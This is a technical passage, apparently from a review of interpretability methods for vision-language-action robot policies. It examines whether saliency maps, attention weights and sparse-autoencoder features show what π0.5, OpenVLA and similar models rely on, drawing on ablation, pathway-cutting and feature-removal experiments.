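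The analysis also pools the training tasks, where the policy succeeded in 59 percent of attempts, with the new tasks, where it succeeded in 24 percent. If the ratio were higher on new tasks, pooling alone would produce a negative correlation. The split between training and new tasks accounts for about 24 percent of the variance in success rates across individual tasks, so with no correlation within the groups, the pooled correlation could be no stronger than −0.49. To reach −0.77, the combined correlation within the groups must be at least as strong as −0.68.

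That leaves the possibility that some tasks are difficult for reasons that also raise the ratio. The robot never succeeded at three of the training tasks, fitting a ring onto a peg, placing cups on a holder and putting shapes into a sorter, all of which require precision. Small objects make a task harder and also leave more background in the image, which raises the ratio. Failure and a high ratio would then be correlated even if the background had no influence on the robot. Comparing tasks with objects of similar size, or changing only the background within one task, would test this explanation.

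Zhang and colleagues describe their scoring as strictly offline. They got exact masks for the nuisance regions by replaying recorded episodes, but the success rates come from new attempts with the objects in new positions. The correlation therefore compares tasks and doesn't show whether attempts at the same task fail more often when the policy gives the background more weight. It also doesn't show whether the policy needs the background, because a policy could need it for every task and still do worse on the tasks where the background has a higher score.

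#### Closing a jar

A policy can succeed often while the background receives high scores, as the jar-closing task shows. π0.5 succeeded in 109 of 125 attempts. ISS highlighted the gripper's fingers and the jar's lid in the wrist camera's view, and the arm in the front view. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the policy has learned the structure of the task but retains "a residual dependence on irrelevant environmental contexts".

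They give the ratios for one moment of the task after four different alterations of the image:

| Camera | Noise | Texture | Warping | Blurred patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Front | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Overhead | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.31 |

About a fifth to a half of the top-scoring area in the front and overhead views lay in nuisance regions. But the wrist camera sees little background, and some of the difference between cameras may come from the scores that ISS gives to ignored regions. Even if the background affects the action, the policy might close the jar just as often without that influence, because feedback corrects for it or the task tolerates it. The figures fit a policy that succeeds despite the background or one that uses the background to guide its movements.

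### A distractor may be a landmark

A policy could use a stationary object to judge where other things are. The pencil pouch in *EyeRobot 2.0*, which the researchers called a sort of anchor, may be an example.

The robot's design makes this plausible. A small network, the target selector, chooses which object to look at. It earns a higher reward when the network that controls the arms predicts the demonstrated movements more accurately from the resulting view. The selector would therefore have kept looking at the pouch during training if doing so improved these predictions. The robot also represents its grippers' positions and movements relative to the point it is looking at, so this frame of reference stays still when the robot looks at something that doesn't move.

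In simulated experiments, success depended heavily on the frame. The full system succeeded in 74 percent of trials on average, but in only 53 percent when it represented movements in fixed world coordinates. When it had to look at one object throughout, it succeeded in 69 percent with the best choice of object and 50 percent with the worst. Looking at one object can therefore work almost as well as switching between objects, but only if it is the right object. These experiments did not include the marker task, so they support the anchor explanation without testing it on the pouch.

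Whether the pouch is a distractor is also debatable. The target selector can only choose from objects that the task involves, and the robot later has to stand the pouch upright, put the marker inside and close the zip. The pouch is irrelevant while the robot caps the marker, but not to the task as a whole. A single label for the whole episode would not capture this. DTP and NMR could both count a useful landmark as irrelevant, DTP because the instruction might not mention it, and NMR because the landmark might be part of a wall.

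Moving or removing the pouch would help distinguish the explanations. If the robot uses the pouch to locate the marker, moving it 5 cm to the left while the marker stays in place should shift the gripper's path to the left, and removing it during the capping stage should lower success at that stage. If the pouch is a distraction, removing it should raise success. If neither change has an effect, the robot looks at the pouch without needing it.

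Objects that really were irrelevant made the same robot fail much more often. When the researchers scattered colourful objects on the table, it took a wrench from a toolbox in 5 of 25 attempts and put a tea bag in a cup in 4 of 25, compared with 19 and 20 of 25 without the extra objects. The object positions may have differed between the two tests, but that is unlikely to explain such large drops. The researchers observed that the robot usually reached for the correct object when looking at it, and mostly missed its grasps when looking in the wrong place. Looking at something other than the current target can therefore accompany either success or failure, depending on the object.

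### Painting distractors out of the image

In 2024, Hancock and colleagues used action sensitivity to decide which irrelevant objects to remove. Their method, BYOVLA ("Bring Your Own VLA"), uses the vision-language model GPT-4o to identify regions of the first image that are irrelevant to the task. It then measures how sensitive the policy's actions are to each region. If the sensitivity is above a threshold, BYOVLA paints the object out of the image, or recolours the region if it is part of the background. The policy then acts on the edited image.

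Hancock and colleagues tested BYOVLA with two VLAs, Octo and OpenVLA, on putting a carrot on a plate and an eggplant in a pot, with five to seven extra objects or a changed background. BYOVLA raised success by 20 to 40 percentage points over the unmodified policy. Most comparisons used 15 trials per method, so the standard error of a difference between two success rates near 50 percent is about 18 points. Chance could therefore explain a gain of 20 points but is unlikely to explain one of 40. Images from the training data gave a threshold for objects of 4 millimetres, but the researchers lowered it to 2 after a few trials in their own toy kitchen, so they tuned the method partly on the test setting.

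This tests irrelevant influence more directly than comparing heatmaps does, because it removes the influence and counts successes. The results suggest that the edited regions together lowered the success rate. They don't show that every region above the threshold was harmful, since the method edits them all at once. The policies still succeeded in some trials with the distractors in view, so the distractors made success less likely but did not always prevent it.

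Hancock and colleagues compared BYOVLA with a version that painted out everything GPT-4o classed as irrelevant, whether or not the policy was sensitive to it. BYOVLA did significantly better. In one example, it removed a towel, an orange and a donut, and the robot put the carrot on the plate. The other version also removed a knife and a cup, and the robot failed. Their explanation is that image editing leaves artefacts, so fewer edits are safer. The policy could also have been using the knife and the cup as landmarks. This is less likely, because blurring either one had only a small effect on the action, but one pair of attempts is too little evidence to be sure.

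Another comparison used Grad-CAM instead of the sensitivity test to choose which regions to edit. Grad-CAM missed most of the irrelevant objects that the policy was sensitive to, and editing the regions it identified did not restore the policy's normal performance. Success rates were higher with the sensitivity test, which measures changes in the action. However, this version of Grad-CAM used a single middle layer of Octo and kept only the top quarter of the range of scores, so other settings might have done better.

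### Training the saliency map towards task objects

Another approach is to change the policy during training so that its saliency falls on the right objects. *AutoFocus-IL* (2025), which Zhang and colleagues cite in their discussion of attention to irrelevant regions, uses saliency maps from a vision-language model to guide imitation learning towards task objects. In its simplest form, training of this kind adds a penalty to the imitation loss:

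L = L_imitation + λ × (saliency outside the task objects)

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. Because training with the penalty pushes the network to produce heatmaps that are brighter on the task objects, these maps are no longer independent evidence that the policy relies on those objects, even if the trained policy also succeeds more often.

The toy policy, u = 0.5e + 0.1d, shows how a network can reduce the penalty without improving. In all its training images, the distractor is at d = 4. If the saliency map shows gradients, the penalty pushes the gradient for d towards zero. The network could do this by replacing 0.1d with the constant 0.4. The distractor would disappear from the map, but the arm would still stop 0.8 cm past the target, and removing the distractor would no longer help.

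Or the network could add 0.4 whenever the distractor is visible, wherever it is. The gradient with respect to its position would again be zero, but removing the distractor would change every command by 0.4, and the arm would stop on the target. In both cases the heatmap would look ideal, and the policy would behave in the training scenes exactly as it did before the penalty.

A real increase in success would show that the training helped, but not why. The masks show where the task objects are, which ordinary imitation does not. A penalty can also keep the network from fitting chance patterns in a small dataset, regardless of which regions it favours. To separate these explanations, researchers could train a second policy with masks of the same size in the wrong places, much as Li and colleagues hid random tokens for comparison. If only the correct masks improve success, their position matters.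 To check whether the heatmaps are accurate, researchers would still need to change both the highlighted and the dark regions and observe what the robot does.

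## Does attention on the right object show that it guides the arm?

A heatmap that highlights the target needs the same tests as one that highlights a distractor. Suppose the map for the cup-and-plate robot is brightest on the plate. The policy may be steering towards the plate it sees, or it may be going to the spot where the plate always stood during training. Both produce the same movement in the training scenes, so neither the map nor the success rate can distinguish them, but a test with the plate moved can.

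### Targets that move or disappear

*LIBERO-PRO* (2025), which tests policies on altered LIBERO scenes, reports that when a bottle of salad dressing was missing from a scene, the arm still went to the bottle's usual place and closed its gripper on nothing.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten VLAs under two changes to the layout of objects. When objects were added, the success of five of the models fell only slightly, and the paper took this as a sign that these models focus on the target. When the target was moved, success dropped sharply, and the paper concluded that the models had learned positions rather than objects. The second result undermines the first inference, because an arm that always goes to the same spot will also ignore added objects.

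### The scene shortcut and the instruction shortcut

An arm that returns to a familiar place could be responding to the scene or to the instruction. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang and colleagues (not the group that designed ISS) varied each separately in five tasks from LIBERO's Object group. In one test, they swapped the requested object with another and kept the instruction. In the other, they kept the scene and requested a different object in it. They recorded where the gripper first closed and counted a "reach" if it closed on the requested object.

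They tested π0.5, π0, a variant of π0 called π0-FAST that generates actions as tokens, OpenVLA-OFT, and two lightweight models, SmolVLA and TurboVLA. The table gives the share of episodes in which the gripper first closed at each place:

| Model | Object moved: on the object | Object moved: at its training place | New request: at the original task's place | New request: at the new object's training place | New request: on the new object |
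|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| TurboVLA | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 0% | 100% | 83.5% | 15% | 0% |
| π0-FAST | 0% | 99.5% | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0% |
| π0 | 0% | 98.5% | 0% | 98.5% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 21% | 60.5% | 18% | 78.5% | 1% |

OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA mostly follow a *scene shortcut*, in which the arm goes where the scene's original task would take it, whatever the instruction names. The three π models mostly follow an *instruction shortcut*, in which the arm goes to where the named object stood in training, even if something else is there now.

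The scene shortcut helps explain why some policies succeed without a usable instruction. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success on the Object group hardly changed. Success fell to nearly zero when every camera image was black, so the models need the image. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) notes that each task in the Object group has its own distractors, so the scene alone identifies the task. With unreadable instructions, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 97 to 100 percent of episodes in this group, and π0.5 in 62 to 72 percent.

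In the Goal group, all ten tasks share one scene. A version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four groups succeeded there only 10 percent of the time when the instructions were unreadable, about the rate expected from guessing the task. Fei and colleagues report a large drop only in the Long group, which is hard to reconcile with this result.

A policy may therefore use the distractors in the Object group to identify which object to fetch. A high attribution score on a distractor could be correct, and the policy could need that distractor, even though a person given the instruction would not. Fei and colleagues added objects but left the original distractors in view, so testing this would require replacing those distractors.

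### Attention follows the object but the arm does not

Zhang and colleagues then asked whether the models still located the requested object in the image. They measured name attention, which is the attention from the words naming an object to the image patches showing it, divided by the average over the image.

In π0.5, attention from an object's name in the instruction followed the object. Moving a wine bottle raised the share of its name's attention on the bottle's new position from 0 to 30 percent. Across nine moved objects, the name's attention on the object's image patches was 6.4 times the image average, compared with 1.3 times on the same patches when the instruction named something else. In the four other models measured, attention on the object stayed between 0.8 and 1.5 times the average even when the instruction named it.

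The mismatch between attention and behaviour is clearest when only the request changes. In 50 opening frames from these scenes, π0.5's name attention was typically 4.5 times the average on the requested object and 2.3 times on whatever stood at that object's training place. But the gripper first closed on the requested object in 2 of 200 episodes and at the training place in 157, so using the attention map to predict where the arm would go would almost always have given the wrong answer.

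π0.5 might locate the object but never use its location, or it might use the location while something else pulls the arm more strongly towards the training place. Attention weights cannot show which explanation is right, so Zhang and colleagues intervened on the network.

### Cutting the two routes from instruction to action

In π0.5, the instruction can reach the action tokens by two routes:

- In the *grounding pathway*, image tokens take information from the instruction, and the action tokens then read the image tokens.
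- In the *direct pathway*, the action tokens read the instruction tokens themselves.

Zhang and colleagues cut each route by setting its attention weights to zero in every layer, without changing the image or the instruction. The grounding cut stops image tokens from attending to the instruction, and the direct cut stops action tokens from doing so. To check that the cuts worked, they altered what the network had computed for the instruction tokens. This changed the action in every episode when the direct route was intact, but did not change it when that route was cut.

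If π0.5 never used its grounding, the grounding cut should make no difference to the number of reaches. If the direct pathway pulls the arm away from the object, the direct cut should produce more reaches. The results for 200 episodes with moved objects were:

| Condition | Reaches | Closes at the training place | Task successes | Action tokens' attention to the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cut | 29 | 119 | 15 | 1 |
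| Grounding pathway cut | 0 | 112 | 5 | 0.54 |
| Direct pathway cut | 64 | 61 | 81 | 1.04 |

The last column gives the attention relative to the same episode with no cut, for the median episode.

The grounding pathway guides the arm, since no reaches remained without it, but the direct pathway often overrides it. Cutting the direct pathway led to extra reaches. These also depended on grounding, because only 4 reaches occurred when both pathways were cut.

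The count of 64 understates the effect. In two of the five tasks, the swap put the requested object at a place where other tasks had trained the arm to go. Zhang and colleagues did not count closing on the object there as a reach, because a shortcut could have caused it, but they kept those episodes in the total. Only 120 of the 200 episodes could therefore count as reaches, and among those the rate rose from 24 to 53 percent. Successes outnumbered reaches because they were counted in all five tasks.

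The attention column matters most for reading heatmaps, because the direct cut raised success from 15 to 81 episodes while the action tokens' attention to the object barely changed. The action tokens produce the movement, so their attention map is closer to the action than name attention is. Even so, the maps at the start of the episode would have looked much the same for a policy that usually failed and one that succeeded more than five times as often. The attention weights on the object do not measure how strongly the instruction pulls the arm elsewhere.

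The grounding cut lowered attention by almost half and eliminated the reaches, so attention had some relation to behaviour. But nobody could have inferred the effect of the direct cut from the attention map.

#### The same cut in familiar scenes

In the original scenes, the direct cut still left 199 of 200 reaches. Zhang and colleagues repeated the cuts with 250 episodes per condition and a longer time limit, which gives necessity gaps for both pathways in both kinds of scene:

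| Scenes | Success with no cut | Grounding cut | Gap | Direct cut | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.4% | 84.0% | 14.4 | 98.8% | −0.4 |
| Object moved | 14.8% | 4.0% | 10.8 | 38.0% | −23.2 |

Even the grounding pathway, which the arm needs to find a moved object, adds only 14 percentage points to the success rate in the original scenes. Most of the time, the arm can reach the object there by going to its usual place. So high success in familiar scenes doesn't show that the policy finds the object by looking, even if its attention is on the object and it uses that information to some extent.

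#### What the direct pathway carries

To find out what was directing the arm, Zhang and colleagues gave the two pathways different instructions. In a task with a moved carton of orange juice, the image tokens received the original instruction while the action tokens received one for another object. The gripper first closed at that other object's training place in 16 of 50 episodes, but never did so when the action tokens received the original instruction or none. In a task with a can of soup, however, the other object's instruction had much the same effect as cutting the direct pathway. It released the arm from the soup's training place without drawing it to a new one. The direct pathway can evidently carry a learned destination, but how strongly it draws the arm there depends on the instruction.

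The two pathways are also not fully separate. In π0.5, the instruction tokens attend to the image before the action tokens attend to them, so the direct pathway can carry visual information too. When access was cut only to the tokens for the object's name, there were 30 reaches, compared with 29 without a cut, so the shortcut does not depend on those tokens alone.

The study is a preprint, and it tested the cuts only on π0.5 and π0 in a few simulated tasks. In π0, neither cut produced more than a couple of reaches to moved objects, which is consistent with its weak name attention. The main measure is where the gripper closes, which misses cases where the arm closes on the right object and then drops it. But in π0.5, both cuts changed task success (reported in the supplement) in the same direction as reaches.

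### What name attention did predict

Zhang and colleagues used the cuts to build a correction called Pathway-Separated Guidance (PSG). As π0.5 turns random noise into actions, the network predicts the direction of each small step, v. At every step, PSG also computes v with each pathway cut. The differences are the pathway's effects, v_g for grounding and v_d for the direct pathway, and PSG replaces v with:

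v + 5v_g − v_d

This strengthens grounding and removes the direct pathway's effect. Over ten tasks with moved objects, reaches rose from 22.0 to 52.6 percent of episodes and success from 16.6 to 40.8 percent, without retraining. Average success on the original LIBERO tasks fell slightly, from 96.7 to 95.2 percent. The researchers chose the weights partly on test episodes, but success also doubled in the episodes not used to choose them, from 13.9 to 28.2 percent.

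Name attention gave some indication of where PSG would help. For soup, butter, chocolate pudding and orange juice, the object's own name drew more attention to it than any other object's name did, and PSG added 21 to 36 reaches in 50 episodes. For barbecue sauce, another object's name drew more attention to the bottle than its own did, and PSG added no reaches. Five objects provide only weak evidence, but name attention may show whether the policy can locate an object, even when it doesn't show whether the arm will go there.

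### Attention that overlaps the robot and the object

In VLA-Trace, Shi and colleagues measured where the action tokens' attention fell while π0.5 and OpenVLA performed the ten tasks in LIBERO's Long group. They took the 10 percent of image patches that received the most attention and measured their overlap with the robot and the task objects, dividing the shared area by the combined area. The overlap was 0.22 for π0.5 and 0.20 for OpenVLA. With the objects alone, it was 0.14 and 0.15. They infer that attention falls on the wider area where the robot and objects interact.

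Part of this difference comes from the size of the regions. Patches chosen at random would have an overlap of about 0.03 with a region that fills 5 percent of the image, and about 0.08 with one that fills 30 percent. A comparison with random patches would show how much of the overlap is due to the policy.

The model with better-placed attention also performed worse. OpenVLA's brightest patch lay on the robot or a task object 96 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for π0.5. In the same group of tasks, without any cuts, OpenVLA succeeded in 58 percent of episodes and π0.5 in 93.5 percent. Two models with such different designs can't establish a general relationship, but they show that a high hit rate doesn't measure competence.

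Shi and colleagues also found that attention moved from one object to the next during a task, for example from a stove to a moka pot. They conclude that the policies track the relevant objects over time. But Zhang and colleagues found that π0.5's action tokens attend more to an object when the gripper is close to it. Attention could therefore move to the pot because the arm has approached it, even if something other than attention guided the arm there.

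#### Blocking pathways in the original scenes

Shi and colleagues also blocked attention between groups of tokens in π0.5. One block stopped the image and the instruction from exchanging information, and the other stopped the action tokens from reading any text. These are the success rates over 200 episodes per group:

| Blocked | Long | Goal | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.5% | 96.0% | 98.5% | 99.5% |
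| Image–instruction exchange | 0% | 11.5% | 77.0% | 71.5% |
| Action tokens' access to text | 39.0% | 96.5% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| Both | 71.5% | 10.5% | 70.5% | 46.0% |

In the Long group, access to the text raises success by 54.5 percentage points when the image and instruction can exchange information, but lowers it by 71.5 points when they can't. So the sign of a necessity gap can depend on the rest of the network as well as on the scene.

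With both blocks in place, the instruction has almost no way to affect the action. The 10.5 percent success rate in the Goal group supports this. The much higher rates in the other groups show how often the scene alone is enough for the policy to succeed.

A token's label can also be a poor guide to how much the policy depends on it. Blocking only the instruction's words lowered success in the Long group by 7.5 points, while blocking only two formatting tokens, a start marker and a line break, lowered it by 36. The formatting tokens have no meaning themselves, but the network may store information in them, much as vision encoders store information in patches of empty background.

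#### Painting over the target

Shi and colleagues painted background over the target, which tests more directly whether the policy needs it to be visible. In the Object group, success fell from 95.6 to 13.0 percent for π0.5 and from 99.8 to 57.0 percent for OpenVLA-OFT, but only from 98.6 to 94.2 percent for another model, X-VLA. Unless the painted patch left a visible trace, X-VLA hardly needed the object to be visible in these scenes, and a heatmap centred on the target would have been misleading. In the Long group, X-VLA's success fell from 96.0 to 46.4 percent, so it did need its targets to be visible there.

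π0.5 shows the large drop even though its arm tends to go to a remembered place. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the instruction sends the arm to the familiar place and vision then adjusts the movement near the object, which would explain both results. When they moved objects by less than 20 cm, π0.5 reached them in 179 of 200 episodes, compared with 16 of 143 at 20 to 30 cm and none of 246 beyond 30 cm. The policy can therefore need to see the target to grasp it, even though the target's position has little influence on where the arm goes.

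## Do the same doubts apply to features inside the network?

The same doubts apply to features inside the network. Saliency maps score parts of the image, whereas internal features are part of what the network computes from it. Each feature is a direction in the network's activations, and each activation contains some amount of it. Later layers compute the movement from these activations, so an internal feature may seem better evidence of what the policy relies on than a bright patch in a heatmap, but researchers still need to find out whether the feature changes the action and whether the task would fail without it.

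### Sparse autoencoders

The individual numbers in a layer rarely correspond to anything a person can name. A network represents more quantities than a layer has numbers, so each number mixes several of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train to separate the mixture. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, use one in MIND, their method for explaining why robots fail. For the activation x of one token, their SAE computes:

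αᵢ = γᵢ × ReLU(W x + b)ᵢ

x̂ = c + Σᵢ αᵢ uᵢ

Here αᵢ is the amount of feature i, uᵢ is its direction, and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of x. W, b, c and the scale γᵢ are fitted numbers. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ αᵢ, where the second term pushes most of the amounts to zero. At layer 20 of OpenVLA, where x has 4,096 numbers, the SAE has 16,384 features, about 50 of which are active at a time.

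SAE reconstructions are imperfect, so a list of SAE features can miss something the policy needs. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* describes replacing OpenVLA's activations with reconstructions that captured 87 to 96 percent of their variance. Success fell to zero at every layer except the last. OpenVLA chooses each part of an action from 256 bins, so a small error can make it choose the wrong bin, which can affect the tokens that follow.

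### How a feature gets its name

An SAE learns its features without labels, so a person usually looks at the moments when a feature is most active and describes what those moments have in common. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) did this for π0.5 and OpenVLA in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*. One feature in π0.5 was active when the gripper was above an object it was about to grasp, and another was active while the robot carried an object to its destination.

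Ahmed and colleagues instead wrote a list of concepts in advance, such as "bowl grasped" and "arm moves down next", and chose names from it by a fixed rule. The concept must be true in at least 90 percent of the cases where the feature fires, and the feature must fire in at least 5 percent of the cases where the concept is true. A name counts only if it passes again on episodes that weren't used to choose it. For OpenVLA, these included a task left out of the SAE's training data. The researchers also fitted an SAE to a copy of OpenVLA with untrained weights, and none of its features got a name that passed both times. The names therefore reflect something the policy learned, unlike some saliency maps in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments.

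A feature can be named "bowl grasped" and still be inactive in 95 percent of the frames where the robot holds the bowl. If the policy uses information about the grasp in those frames, it must represent that information some other way, so removing this feature might change little. The name is also based only on a correlation, like a probe's prediction.

### Clamping a feature to drive the arm

To test whether a feature affects the movement, Ahmed and colleagues clamped it, which means that they fixed its amount at every step of a rollout. They used 1.5 times the largest value observed while fitting the SAE. They tested OpenVLA on one unseen task in each of three LIBERO groups, from six to eight starting states, and measured the share of steps whose action went in the named direction. As controls, they clamped other features to the same multiple or added a random direction of equal size. These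 are six of the 14 concepts:

| Group and concept | No clamp | Feature clamped | Other features | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, move +x | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Spatial, move −y | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Object, move up | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Object, move down | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Goal, move +y | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Goal, turn | 0.14 | 0.92 | 0.14 | 0.18 |

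For twelve of the fourteen concepts, clamping raised the share from between 0.00 and 0.25 to between 0.92 and 1.00. The exceptions were downward movement in the Spatial and Object groups. For the same twelve, neither control raised the share by more than 0.08, so the effect depends on which feature is clamped, not just on the size of the disturbance. Under these conditions, clamping one feature is enough to drive the arm in a given direction. However, some of the clamped features may not have had a confirmed name, because the protocol allowed the best available match when no name was confirmed.

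The clamp does not show that the policy needs the feature. In the toy policy, u = 0.5e + 0.1d, suppose the distractor's position d is an internal feature whose largest value is 4. Clamping it at 1.5 × 4 = 6 makes the arm stop 1.2 cm past the target instead of 0.8 cm, so the task fails if the tolerance is 1 cm. But the arm still succeeds when the feature is removed, so the feature's necessity gap is zero, which only a removal test can show.

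A feature that drives the arm may also have duplicates. When Ahmed and colleagues applied their naming rule to π0.5 on a physical robot, 24 features in one task had confirmed names that covered only 11 concepts about the robot's state. If several features carry the same information, the policy may not need any particular one.

#### A correct name with the opposite effect

In simulation, clamping π0.5's feature for movement along +x reduced that movement instead of increasing it. The share of steps along +x fell from 0.36 to 0.06, compared with 0.48 when random features were clamped. Clamping a feature loosely associated with −x raised the share to 1.00 and lowered task success from 1.00 to 0.00. The drop in success shows that too much of this feature ruins the task, but not that the task requires it.

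Ahmed and colleagues argue that the feature's name is correct and that the reversal comes from how π0.5 encodes its decisions. Probes trained with labels also pointed against the gradient of the action. The way flow matching builds an action may explain the reversal. The network receives a partly finished action xₜ and predicts a correction proportional to x₁ − xₜ, where x₁ is the finished action. If the feature records how far xₜ already goes in the +x direction, increasing it would make the network add less movement in that direction. A feature can therefore predict the action accurately and still push it in the opposite direction.

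#### Hovering and skipping the grasp

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) had already used internal directions linked to speed and direction to change the behaviour of π0 and OpenVLA, including on a physical robot. Swann and colleagues did this with single SAE features in π0.5, adding a multiple of the feature's direction to every token from the tenth time step onwards. Steering with the feature for the moment before a grasp made the robot hover over the object without picking it up, while steering with the feature for carrying made it skip the grasp and go straight to the destination. Both results held in all three tasks they tried.

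The movements fit the names, which supports the interpretation of these two features. But Swann and colleagues also found that many features with a clear meaning had weak or unpredictable effects when added. A convincing set of example frames is therefore not enough to show that a feature affects the arm.

### Removing features and counting successes

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* reports the missing test, removal followed by full rollouts. The researchers scored each SAE feature for a concept by multiplying two numbers: the standardised difference in its activation between tasks with and without the concept, and the fraction of samples in which it was among the 64 most active features. They then subtracted the selected features from the activation h:

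h′ = h − Σ αᵢ uᵢ, summed over the removed features

The rest of h stays the same, including the part that the SAE cannot reconstruct. This avoids the problem that made OpenVLA fail even before anyone removed a feature. The researchers tested more than 15,000 pairs of a concept and a task in five VLAs, including GR00T N1.5, a model from NVIDIA:

| Model | Removals with no effect on success |
|---|---|
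| SmolVLA | 28% |
| π0.5 | 54% |
| GR00T N1.5, action layers | 56% |
| GR00T N1.5, vision-language layers | 73% |
| X-VLA | 82% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92% |

In four of the five models, removing a feature usually left the success rate unchanged, even though the researchers had selected the features for their strong association with a concept. This is direct evidence that a high score inside the network does not show that the policy needs the feature. The percentages are harder to compare with each other, because a removal can have no effect when the task does not involve the concept, when other features duplicate the removed one, or when there are too few rollouts to detect a small change.

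Some removals did lower success by more than 50 points. The researchers call the concepts behind these drops "kill switches", and 70 percent of them were objects such as a bowl, a cabinet or a mug. In π0.5, each kill switch affected an average of 21 tasks. The policy evidently needed the removed directions, but perhaps for something other than representing the bowl or the mug. The researchers acknowledge that some features encode general movements instead of a distinct concept. Removing unrelated features of similar strength from the same layer would show how much of the damage is specific to the named feature.

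They also ran a smaller test in the last layer of π0.5's action expert. They found the 20 of its 1,024 activation numbers that best distinguished four tasks and replaced them with values from a different task. Success stayed at 100 percent for three of five task pairs and was 67 percent for a fourth. Replacing all 1,024 numbers reduced success to zero for four of the five. Replacing the 15 numbers most closely linked to the arm's movement gave the same pattern as replacing the 20.

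The paper concludes that π0.5 stores goals and movements in separate parts of the layer. A simpler explanation is that neither small set matters much by itself. If the 15 movement numbers controlled the arm, replacing them with values from another task should have sent it the wrong way. Replacing 20 numbers chosen at random would help distinguish these explanations.

The effect of removing larger parts of a network also depends on the method. Setting all the activations at any one of X-VLA's 24 layers to zero reduced success to zero. *Drop-Then-Recovery* (2026), which removes whole transformer blocks, finds that the language backbones of VLAs are highly redundant for manipulation, while the vision and action parts matter more. Zeroing a layer can also erase what earlier layers passed forward, whereas removing a block can let that information continue to the next one.

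### An exact explanation of an alarm

MIND uses its named features to detect failures. It records how long each feature has been active and how often it has switched on and off, and combines these numbers z into an alarm score, s = w · z + w₀. Because the score is linear, it splits exactly into one term per number:

s − s̄ = Σⱼ wⱼ (zⱼ − z̄ⱼ)

Here z̄ and s̄ are the averages over successful frames. For π0.5 in simulation, Ahmed and colleagues instead used a tree-based score, to which this formula does not apply. It detected 99 percent of failures and gave false alarms in 3 percent of successful episodes.

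The terms are exact attribution scores for the linear alarm, but they do not identify the cause of the failure. If the gripper misses the bowl, the "bowl grasped" feature stays inactive and raises the alarm, even though the miss caused the inactivity. Ahmed and colleagues had a language model write a diagnosis from the features' record and the largest contributions. The language model named the right type of failure in 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases, and a simple rule applied to the same record was right in 16. They attribute the errors to the concept list, which lacks the phases that distinguish some failures.

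### How general are the features?

Swann and colleagues classified most SAE features as memorised, meaning they respond to a particular episode or scene, or to a narrow variant of a task. They labelled 30 features by hand for each of two datasets and fitted a classifier to four measures of activity, such as the share of episodes in which a feature fires. The classifier put 97.4 percent of π0.5's features in the memorised group after training on LIBERO, and 89.2 percent after training on DROID, a more varied set of robot recordings. The figure for OpenVLA was 99.6 percent.

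Ahmed and colleagues dispute this. They say that Swann and colleagues averaged all the tokens in a frame before fitting the SAE, and that fitting it to each token separately reveals many general features. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* partly supports the concern about averaging. Replacing π0.5's activations with reconstructions averaged over the action tokens cut success from 96 to 8 percent, while reconstructing each token separately cut it only to 94 percent. But X-VLA did slightly better with averaging, so the effect of averaging depends on the model.

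The counts for OpenVLA are closer than the dispute suggests. In each LIBERO group, between 28 and 59 of Ahmed and colleagues' 16,384 features (less than 0.4 percent) had names that held at new starting states. Swann and colleagues classed 42 of 9,389 features (about 0.4 percent) as general. Neither count establishes how many general features there are, because Ahmed and colleagues could only name features that matched their list, and Swann and colleagues note that their classifier can label a general feature as memorised if it responds to a rare event.

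The two studies also use different standards. For π0.5 in simulation, Ahmed and colleagues required a feature's name to still fit on new layouts of the same task, while Swann and colleagues looked for activity across different tasks and scenes. A feature specific to one task in one kitchen could meet the first standard but not the second.

Another experiment fits the view that VLAs memorise movements. A later version of *Not All Features Are Created Equal* reports copying activations from one task into a rollout of another. π0.5's actions resembled those of the first task in 99.6 percent of 1,968 episodes, compared with 22 percent of 50 episodes in a control that used random directions of matched size. The researchers conclude that the activations encode movements to fixed places. However, if the copied activations include the last layer, the network will largely reproduce the first task's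 commands whatever the activations encode. General features such as "move down next" could also combine to produce a memorised route.

The results for OpenVLA-OFT are less settled because they changed between the two versions of the paper. The reported share of episodes that resembled the first task rose from 77.9 to 96.4 percent, and the reported success rate at the second task fell from about 50 to 5 percent.

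### Activation patching and its approximation

Researchers can use activation patching, the test of sufficiency that Shi and colleagues describe, to find where in the network a piece of information affects the output. Suppose that a clean run has the correct instruction and a corrupted run has an altered one. The experimenter repeats the corrupted run with the clean activation at layer ℓ and measures the change in some number M:

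effect(ℓ) = M(corrupted run with clean activation at ℓ) − M(corrupted run)

This takes another pass through the network for every layer and position. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

effect(ℓ) ≈ (a_clean − a_corrupt) · ∂M/∂a, with the gradient taken in the corrupted run

The formula resembles gradient times input, with the change in the activation in place of the input, and it has the same weakness when the response is not linear. The toy policy with a speed limit, u = min(1, 0.5e), is an example, with the command as M. If the corrupted value of e is 10 and the clean value is 1, patching changes the command from 1 to 0.5, but the estimated effect is zero because the gradient at 10 is zero. If the two values are swapped, the real effect is 0.5, but the estimate is 9 × 0.5 = 4.5.

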